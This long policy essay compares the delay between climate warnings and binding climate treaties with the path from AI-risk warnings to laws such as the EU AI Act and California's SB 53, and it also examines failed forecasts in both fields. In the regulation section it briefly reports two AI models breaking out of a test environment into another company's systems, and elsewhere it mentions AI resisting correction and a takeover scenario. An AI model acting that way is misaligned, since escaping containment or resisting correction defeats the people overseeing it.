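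Governments' climate policies do not fit the claim that they want to spread alarm. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, although governments had agreed in Paris to stay well below 2 °C. Chatonsky, who thinks the world is barely taking AI risk seriously, considers the climate response enormous by comparison but still not enough. Governments that wanted to spread alarm would also be eager for the next IPCC assessment, but in October they failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish it, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026). They were divided, since AFP's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026) reports that many countries wanted the assessment in time for a UN climate summit in 2028.

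National interest explains part of this. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait behaved in Madrid as oil exporters might, but they pushed towards dismissal rather than alarm. National interest explains American policy towards AI least well, because the policy changed with the government over fifteen months in which the country's interests hardly changed. At the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. At the Paris summit in February 2025, her successor, J.D. Vance, said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety".

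### Whether the dissent slowed anything

Objections inside the IPCC weakened an adjective in 1995, but it is hard to find a policy they delayed. Seitz's louder attack from outside did not stop the treaty talks either. In July 1996, five weeks after Seitz's article, Timothy Wirth, the former senator who had arranged Hansen's 1988 hearing, represented the United States at a climate conference in Geneva. He rejected the allegations against the IPCC and called for binding targets for the first time. The following summer, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against the kind of treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol. Its resolution cited harm to the American economy and the lack of limits on developing countries, but did not mention doubts about the science.

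Attacks from outside the IPCC probably did more harm later than dissent within it. In 1998, opponents of Kyoto budgeted for a critique of the IPCC's work, and in 2001 President George W. Bush cited incomplete knowledge when he rejected the protocol. They could draw on years of accusations that the IPCC was corrupt, whereas Landsea's and Tol's departures came afterwards. It is uncertain how much these accusations mattered compared with concerns about the cost of cutting emissions, since the same people usually raised both.

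Neither kind of dissent seems to have had much effect on AI policy so far. Seoighe's objection did not stop Ireland or anyone else from backing the next edition, and the United States withdrew after a change of president, not because of a dispute over the text. Opponents of AI regulation can already quote the 2026 report, where Bengio's writers state that some experts consider loss of control implausible. Including that statement is honest and probably also safer than omitting it, since Seitz built his case on cautious sentences that Santer had removed from a draft and would have had much less to criticize if they had stayed.

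## Failed dated predictions and their use against the warnings

Predictions that had visibly failed were easier for opponents of climate policy to use than the IPCC's own cautious sentences. Watts Up With That?, the site that published Worrall's article against the AI warnings, keeps a "failed climate prediction timeline". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, keeps a similar record of failed AI predictions.

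The predictions that critics cite fall into four groups:

- forecasts that somebody made and got wrong
- conditional forecasts whose stated condition never came about
- policy deadlines that people misread as dates of doom
- claims that the field never made

A failed forecast counts against the person who made it, and against the whole field if most specialists agreed with it. Other predictions cited as failures mostly show how easily people misread warnings.

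### Arctic ice, "12 years" and global cooling

Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at the University of Cambridge, predicted in 2012 that the Arctic would lose its summer sea ice by 2015 or 2016. The ice had just shrunk to a record low, and he assumed the steep fall in its volume would continue. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remains, but at its smallest in 2016 the ice still covered about 4.1 million. Most of his colleagues had expected the first ice-free summer decades later, so his mistake is weak evidence against them. When they were wrong about Arctic ice, they had more often predicted too little loss.

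The "12 years" come from an IPCC report of October 2018, which found that holding warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers turned this into 12 years to prevent a catastrophe. In January 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change, though she later said she had not meant it literally. That spring Myles Allen, a lead author on the IPCC report, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. The report gave 2030 as a date for emissions cuts and did not predict a sudden disaster that year. Missing the target makes more warming likely, and the damage grows with each fraction of a degree. Critics who mock the date in 2030 will be refuting a slogan that campaigners did much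 to spread, rather than the report's findings.

Critics also say that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. The world had cooled slightly since the 1940s, and in 1975 Newsweek ran an article called "The Cooling World". In 2008, Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck checked the claim against climate papers from 1965 to 1979 and found that 7 pointed to cooling, 44 pointed to warming and 20 were neutral. A few scientists did fear cooling, so Newsweek did not invent the idea, but it was never the field's general view.

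### Hansen's three scenarios

James Hansen's 1988 projections are harder to classify because he published three. He and his colleagues at NASA ran one climate model with three assumptions about future human emissions.

| Scenario | Greenhouse gases | Large volcanic eruption in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| A | Emissions keep growing by about 1.5% a year | None |
| B | Growth slows, so forcing rises by about the same amount each year | One, in 1995 |
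| C | Rapid cuts, so forcing stops rising after 2000 | One, in 1995 |

Hansen's team wrote that Scenario B was perhaps the most plausible and that Scenario A, because it assumed exponential growth, would eventually prove too high. But in his Senate testimony, Hansen called Scenario A "business as usual".

On 27 July 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels showed a House committee Hansen's graph with only scenario A on it. He said that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45 °C of warming between 1988 and 1997, and that the actual warming was about a quarter of that. In the written version, which the Cato Institute (1998) published, he concluded that the threat from global warming was "greatly diminished" and that governments should re-examine the Kyoto Protocol.

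Michaels exaggerated the error. Scenario A was too high by 150 percent, not the 300 percent he claimed, according to the blog post *Pat Michaels* (2010). That is still a large error, so the argument depends on whether scenario A was a fair test. Michaels defended his choice by quoting Hansen's label for the scenario, "business as usual". He wrote that the phrase generally means no significant legislation and no major technological change, and that it was "pretty safe to say" this described the ten years after 1988.

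Skeptical Science's *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 1* reports that the forcing from greenhouse gases over that decade was below Hansen's scenarios A and B and even slightly below C. This was mostly because people emitted fewer chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, than Hansen had assumed. Methane and carbon dioxide also grew less than he had assumed. Governments had agreed in a 1987 treaty to limit CFCs because they destroy the ozone layer. Some of the projected warming therefore did not occur because of that treaty, and Michaels used the shortfall to argue against another one. Skeptical Science concedes that "business as usual" was arguably a poor name for scenario A.

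Hansen's defenders can overstate their case too. Over the three decades after 1988, emissions followed a path between Scenarios B and C. Scenario B projected roughly 50 percent more warming than occurred, while C projected slightly too little. Most of the excess in B again came from CFCs and methane. A wrong assumption about emissions is a real error for a government planning sea walls, which needs to know how much the planet will warm. It matters much less in judging whether Hansen understood how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, which is what Michaels wanted Congress to doubt.

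### How the climate models did as a group

One forecaster's record, good or bad, could be luck. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared the projected warming over time with the recorded warming. They then allowed for errors in the assumed emissions, as Supran and colleagues later did with Exxon's projections.

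Ten of the 17 projections closely matched the observed warming, and 14 did once they were corrected for actual carbon dioxide levels and other drivers. At least four of the seven original misses therefore came largely from wrong assumptions about emissions and other outside influences rather than from the models' physics. NASA reports that the researchers found no sign that the models systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

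Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers, directs the NASA institute that built some of the models, including Hansen's, but the group published its data and code for others to check. In a 2019 summary on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the group said that the accuracy of John Sawyer's 1972 projection, the best of the early ones, was "somewhat fortuitous". The test covered only average surface temperature. A model can get that right and still be wrong about rainfall or ice, and it does not predict how well a society will cope.

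### AI forecasts that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Seven years earlier he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which did not happen until 1997. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists both forecasts, along with others by Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. These forecasts failed badly, but apart from Good, who also worried about control, the men who made them were promising progress, not warning of disaster. Their failures are a reason to distrust the dates AI researchers give, whether the researchers are hopeful or worried about the outcome.

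Geoffrey Hinton's best-known mistake is more relevant because he later became one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or possibly ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and Hinton has admitted he was wrong. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Bolt (2026) cited the forecast in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* as an example of what even the best-placed experts get wrong about AI.

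The example counts somewhat against the warnings. Hinton predicted what would happen to a profession from what a program could do with an image, and overlooked that radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to take and are responsible for the result. Someone who reasons from a capable AI straight to human extinction may be skipping similar steps. But the mistake has little bearing on whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves, which is Hinton's main worry now.

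Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators. Scorecards give this mixed support. By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts. Only one was correct, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the "loudest" forecasts. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly industry review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

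### How to score a probability

Counting hits and misses works for Simon, who spoke as if he were certain, but it works badly for someone who gives probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 20 percent chance. If her estimates are accurate, about two of the events will happen, and a critic who calls one of the other eight a failed prediction has misunderstood her. Even if none of the ten happened, she might only have been unlucky, because accurate estimates would still leave an 11 percent chance of that. If none of twenty such events happened, it would be fair to conclude that her estimates were too high, because the chance of that result would be only about 1 percent if they were accurate.

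The usual way to grade a set of forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. For the ten events, four forecasters would score as follows:

| Chance given to every event | Score if two happen | Score if none happens |
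|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.81 |

If two of the events happen, the person who gave each one a 20 percent chance scores best, although most of them never occurred. The person who ruled them all out scores poorly. But this scoring requires many forecasts with clear outcomes, and human extinction can have at most one.

### The changing dates of "AI 2027"

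Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others released the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025, and they have published enough numbers for outsiders to track their mistakes. "AI 2027" describes AI taking over AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings the resulting superintelligence kills humanity in 2030.

Neither lead author thought this was more likely than not to happen by 2027. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median, the date by which he gave it an even chance, was already 2028. A forecaster's median is later than the most likely year when he gives some weight to much later dates. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He admitted that the team kept the 2027 date partly because changing it would have been annoying.

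AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives both men's medians for AGI over several years:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In January 2026 newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says Kokotajlo rolled back his "timeline for AI doom", and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) calls the forecast a deadline. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the change look larger than it was. An Inc. magazine headline wrongly said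 Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027. But the group had made this confusion likely by putting one year in the forecast's title, and it concedes that it did not display the medians prominently.

There had been some reason to move the dates later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the speed in the scenario. Kokotajlo then moved up his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August his median was November 2027, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed.

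The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at only 50 percent. The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4 percent that so large a speedup would occur by November. If the calculation is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible.

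So the group's dates have been wrong in both directions within two years. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, and few others do it so openly. But dates that move this much are a poor basis for a plan that only works if they are right. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks anyone paying attention should have made a large part of this change months earlier.

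The November forecast, like Hansen's scenario A, is conditional, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments impose a long pause and no such AI appears in 2027, the forecast will not have failed, and critics who quote it without the condition will be repeating Michaels's mistake. The condition could also become an excuse if the forecast does fail. A six-week delay at one company, such as the one Anthropic has announced, would not be enough to excuse the failure.

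### Forecasts that were too slow

Lists of failed AI predictions mostly contain forecasts of things that did not happen in time. They rarely include forecasts that expected too little progress, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that this was the more common mistake over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd writes that what those leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

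| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
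| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters but gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He says his estimate was too low partly because he assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might return to the earlier trend.

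His scoring is limited because he chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them concern tests and revenue in the same short boom, so they were likely to go wrong together. Most forecasters, Todd included, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. Other checks found smaller errors. Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results and found the median close on most tests. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40 percent and AI scored 40.7. The clear exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back in 2023 at 32 milestones that 352 AI scientists had tried to date in 2016, and judged their forecasts about right overall.

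This record weakens the argument that AI insiders always promise too much. Simon did, and so did Hinton on radiologists, but in Todd's comparison the company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than the outsiders'. That doesn't show their fears are well founded, because all these forecasts concern what AI can do or earn. Someone could have predicted every score in the table and still be wrong about whether such a system would turn against people, or succeed if it did. Similarly, Hausfather and colleagues confirmed temperature projections, but not Nordhaus's or anyone else's estimate of the damage.

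### How a warning becomes a deadline

Coxon's resignation post shows how a possibility can turn into a dated prediction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what other people thought possible, and he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger put the probability at more than 10 percent within ten years, but he also gave a condition. NDTV quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

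Retellings soon lost these details. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, kept the "could" but moved the date, since "within a decade" runs to 2036. The computer scientist Cal Newport retold the estimate as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro objects to repeating the warning as if its date were established. He points out that a forecast that dangerous capabilities will exist by 2030 is not a forecast that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that everyone will die by then. Each of those steps needs its own argument beyond a rising benchmark score.

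If people are still alive in 2031, someone will probably call Coxon's warning a failed prediction. That would be unfair, because he wrote "could", which allows for survival. But that wording also means survival can't prove him wrong, so his sentence is a poor forecast even if it was a reasonable warning.

Hubinger's number is better, but waiting will not test it well. Suppose someone gives his 10 percent and a sceptic's 0.1 percent equal chances of being right. If humanity survives the ten years, she should raise the sceptic's chance from 50 percent to only about 53, because both expected survival. To learn more, she would need them to make different predictions about something that should happen sooner, such as whether AI systems start to resist correction outside laboratory tests. Davila Montenegro similarly writes that a credible forecast should explain which observations would change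 it.

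## From attention to binding rules: the delays compared up to December 2026

Legislators can pass a law before anyone knows whose forecast is right, and by 2026 they had passed several on AI. The first of these came much sooner after public attention to AI jumped than the first binding limits on greenhouse gases did after attention to climate change jumped. But an early law may do little about the danger. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions have grown by about two-thirds since 1990, and AI progress has sped up since the first AI laws took effect.

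### What the climate treaties required

Governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992, four years after James Hansen's testimony. Each member must publish an inventory of its emissions and draw up measures to limit them. Industrial countries also agreed to "aim" at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but American negotiators had insisted on unenforceable wording. The United States, Japan and Canada all missed the target.

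The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each of 37 industrial countries its own emissions limit for 2008 to 2012. The limits averaged about 5 percent below 1990 levels. A country that exceeded its limit would have the excess, plus 30 percent, deducted from its next allowance. The protocol could take effect only after countries that produced 55 percent of the industrial world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Because the United States stayed out, that did not happen until Russia joined in late 2004. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving and never faced the penalty.

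In 2015, negotiators in Paris gave up on assigning emissions limits to countries. The Paris Agreement requires nearly every country to submit a target every five years and report on its progress, but each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. As a result, the agreement covers far more of the world's emissions than the Kyoto Protocol did but requires less of each member.

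### Emissions after the treaties

In 1990 people released nearly 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by burning fossil fuels and making cement. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated the figure for 2025 at about 38 billion. The total fell in a few of the years between, most sharply in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Emissions kept rising, but they might have risen faster without climate rules. Shaikh Eskander and Samuel Fankhauser compared 133 countries and estimated in 2020 that national climate laws had cut emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, more than the United States emitted that year. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2012 that countries with binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol reduced their own emissions by about 7 percent but imported more goods made by burning fuel elsewhere, so the protocol probably did not reduce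 global emissions. Both results depend on estimates of what countries would have emitted otherwise, which nobody can observe. Still, they suggest that climate rules had a measurable effect within about twenty years of the first treaty, though not enough to stop emissions from growing.

### The first AI laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of generative AI. The proposal mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. National governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *European Council gives final approval to EU AI Act*. China had already issued binding rules for generative AI in July 2023, but they dealt mostly with the content that chatbots produce. The Commission still calls the AI Act the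 first legal framework on AI anywhere on its page about the law.

The Act's rules on catastrophic risk apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

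The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some legislators wanted the Office to do more. In July, two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

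The EU has also postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education, where the feared harms are discrimination and error. These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* says the change entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

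The rules for the most advanced models stayed on schedule, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. So the EU delayed protections against present harms but not those against catastrophic ones.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must make sure AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty sets no fines, does not cover national defence, and does not deal specifically with catastrophe.

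California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish how they assess such risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

Federal officials have tried to override state laws like this one. After the Senate removed a ban on state AI laws from its 2025 tax bill, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge those laws in court. In 2026 his administration asked Congress to replace them with a national policy that would create no new regulator. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the plan as a proposal that has not become law. Trump's own rules for advanced models grew weaker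 during drafting. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an early version would have required 90 days of testing before release. The order he signed in June invites companies to submit their models for review 30 days before release.

### Promises made in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely, and Dario Amodei told reporters that it was just "a start". *White House unveils 'super intelligence'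 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the steps listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish and no penalty for missing a date.

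The controls are relevant to AI risk. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes the summer's incidents fairly well. An auditor with good access could also tell the public things that only METR's reviewers have seen so far, if the company allows it to publish them.

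Britain wants an international agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government hopes to conclude while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
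- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham has asked for agreement on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, but has not said whether the compact would be binding. Margaret Thatcher was more specific in 1989, when she called for a climate treaty with binding protocols. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China. Britain will have no dedicated AI law in the meantime because the government wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

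Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreeing on the need for "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, and that China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

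| Measure | Can anyone enforce it? | Does it address catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | From December 2027 and August 2028 | No |
| Council of Europe convention | It binds countries that ratify it, without fines | Not specifically |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes |
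| Trump's executive order of June 2026 | No, companies may decline the review | In part, mainly through cybersecurity |
| White House accord | No | In part, through auditing and controls |
| Manchester Compact | Only a proposal | Yes |
| Trump–Xi talks | No | They discussed human control |

The two enforceable measures that address catastrophe mainly require developers to examine and report risks. The EU can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, which California cannot do under SB 53.

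### The delays side by side

The table shows the number of years from each starting year to the climate treaties or to the AI Act, the first binding law that covers catastrophic risk from AI. Each row gives the climate starting year first and the AI starting year second.

| Start of the count | Climate convention (1992) | Kyoto adopted (1997) | Kyoto in force (2005) | AI Act adopted (2024) | AI Act enforceable on advanced models (2026) |
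|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning (1896, 1951) | 96 | 101 | 109 | 73 | 75 |
| Official study, as part of a wider report (1965, 2016) | 27 | 32 | 40 | 8 | 10 |
| Official study devoted to the danger (1979, 2024) | 13 | 18 | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| Jump in salience (1988, 2023) | 4 | 9 | 17 | 1 | 3 |

The AI law came one year after attention to AI jumped. After the same kind of jump for climate, a treaty without emissions limits took four years and a treaty with limits took nine. In both cases, well over half a century passed between the first warning and binding rules.

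The zero in the third row is a coincidence. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out in the same month that European governments approved the Act, so it cannot have influenced them. Counting instead from the 2009 panel of AI researchers, which a scientific society convened without government involvement, gives a delay of 15 years.

The one-year gap after 2023 also makes the legislators look faster than they were. They had been working on the Act for two years when the alarm began, so they could add rules for advanced models to an existing bill, as we would expect from Kingdon's account. Starting from scratch in 2023 would surely have taken longer. The comparison is also between a law for one region and treaties that needed the consent of most of the world. Counting Finland's carbon tax as the first climate law would reduce the difference between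 the two delays to a year.

The first row depends on what counts as a warning. If a warning has to express alarm, the delay was twice as long for AI as for climate. The AI Act came 64 years after Norbert Wiener's warning in 1960, while the Kyoto Protocol came 32 years after President Johnson's advisers gave theirs in 1965.

There is still no worldwide treaty on catastrophic risk from AI. If governments took as long as they did over climate after 1988, they would agree on a framework in 2027 and on binding limits in 2032, and the limits would take legal force in 2040.

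The climate delay was unusually long even for a worldwide environmental danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans four years later. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the first warning and before scientists had firmly established what caused the hole. The protocol took effect in 1989, governments then tightened it several times, and the world has since stopped making nearly all the chemicals it covers. A theoretical warning can lead to binding limits and greatly reduce the cause of the danger within one working lifetime.

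### Whether any rule has slowed AI development

Spending is one measure of the pace. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to $740 billion for the year, mostly on data centres and their equipment. Tom's Hardware put their total for 2025 at about $410 billion. The planned increase of up to 80 percent suggests that the companies don't expect the law to stop them using what they buy.

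Results have sped up too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, when the EU's enforcement powers took effect. As with emissions, progress might have been faster without rules. But neither the EU nor California limits how much computing power a company may use or how soon it may train its next model, so their rules could slow progress only as a side effect. Companies can also keep a product out of a strict market and continue elsewhere, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and released them in other countries.

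The rule most likely to have slowed any AI developer was the US restriction on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. It began in October 2022 and was meant mainly to hold back China's military, rather than to reduce the risks of AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for his company than money. The restrictions may have slowed Chinese developers, but they did not slow the American companies in the lead.

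Voluntary restraint has achieved little so far. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay sets progress back by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the progress still happens because research continues during the delay.

His group expects more from a "waiting period", a time after a company develops a model during which it may not use that model for AI research. Each generation of models helps to build the next, so a wait imposed on every generation adds up. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Amodei wants a law that sets it at 60 to 90 days to begin with, and the group estimated the effect of both:

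| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, from forecasters whose forecast dates have shifted by years. The forecasters also want a much longer slowdown, which could bias them toward judging small steps inadequate, though they publish their forecasting model for others to check. Even if the effects were twice as large as estimated, a waiting period on these terms would gain less than a year.

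*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have now signed, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The White House accord, which followed two months later, sets deadlines for auditors, internal standards and board meetings, but none of them concerns the speed of development.

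## Where the climate precedent does not fit AI

After James Hansen's 1988 testimony, governments took four years to agree on a climate treaty, and emissions during those years added only a few hundredths of a degree of warming. A four-year delay over AI could matter much more, because the technology changes quickly. Some other differences should help governments act sooner on AI than they did on climate, while the rest should slow them down or make delay more harmful.

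### Four years of carbon dioxide and four years of AI

Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. In 2021 the IPCC put it at 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects this year's total at 43.3 billion tonnes, including deforestation and other changes in land use. If governments start the same programme of cuts a year later, they add about one year of present emissions to the eventual total:

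43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 °C ≈ 0.02 °C

Four more years of carbon dioxide emissions would add about 0.08 °C of warming. They would use up the 150 billion tonnes people can still emit before warming reaches 1.5 °C, but the climate of 2030 would still closely resemble today's.

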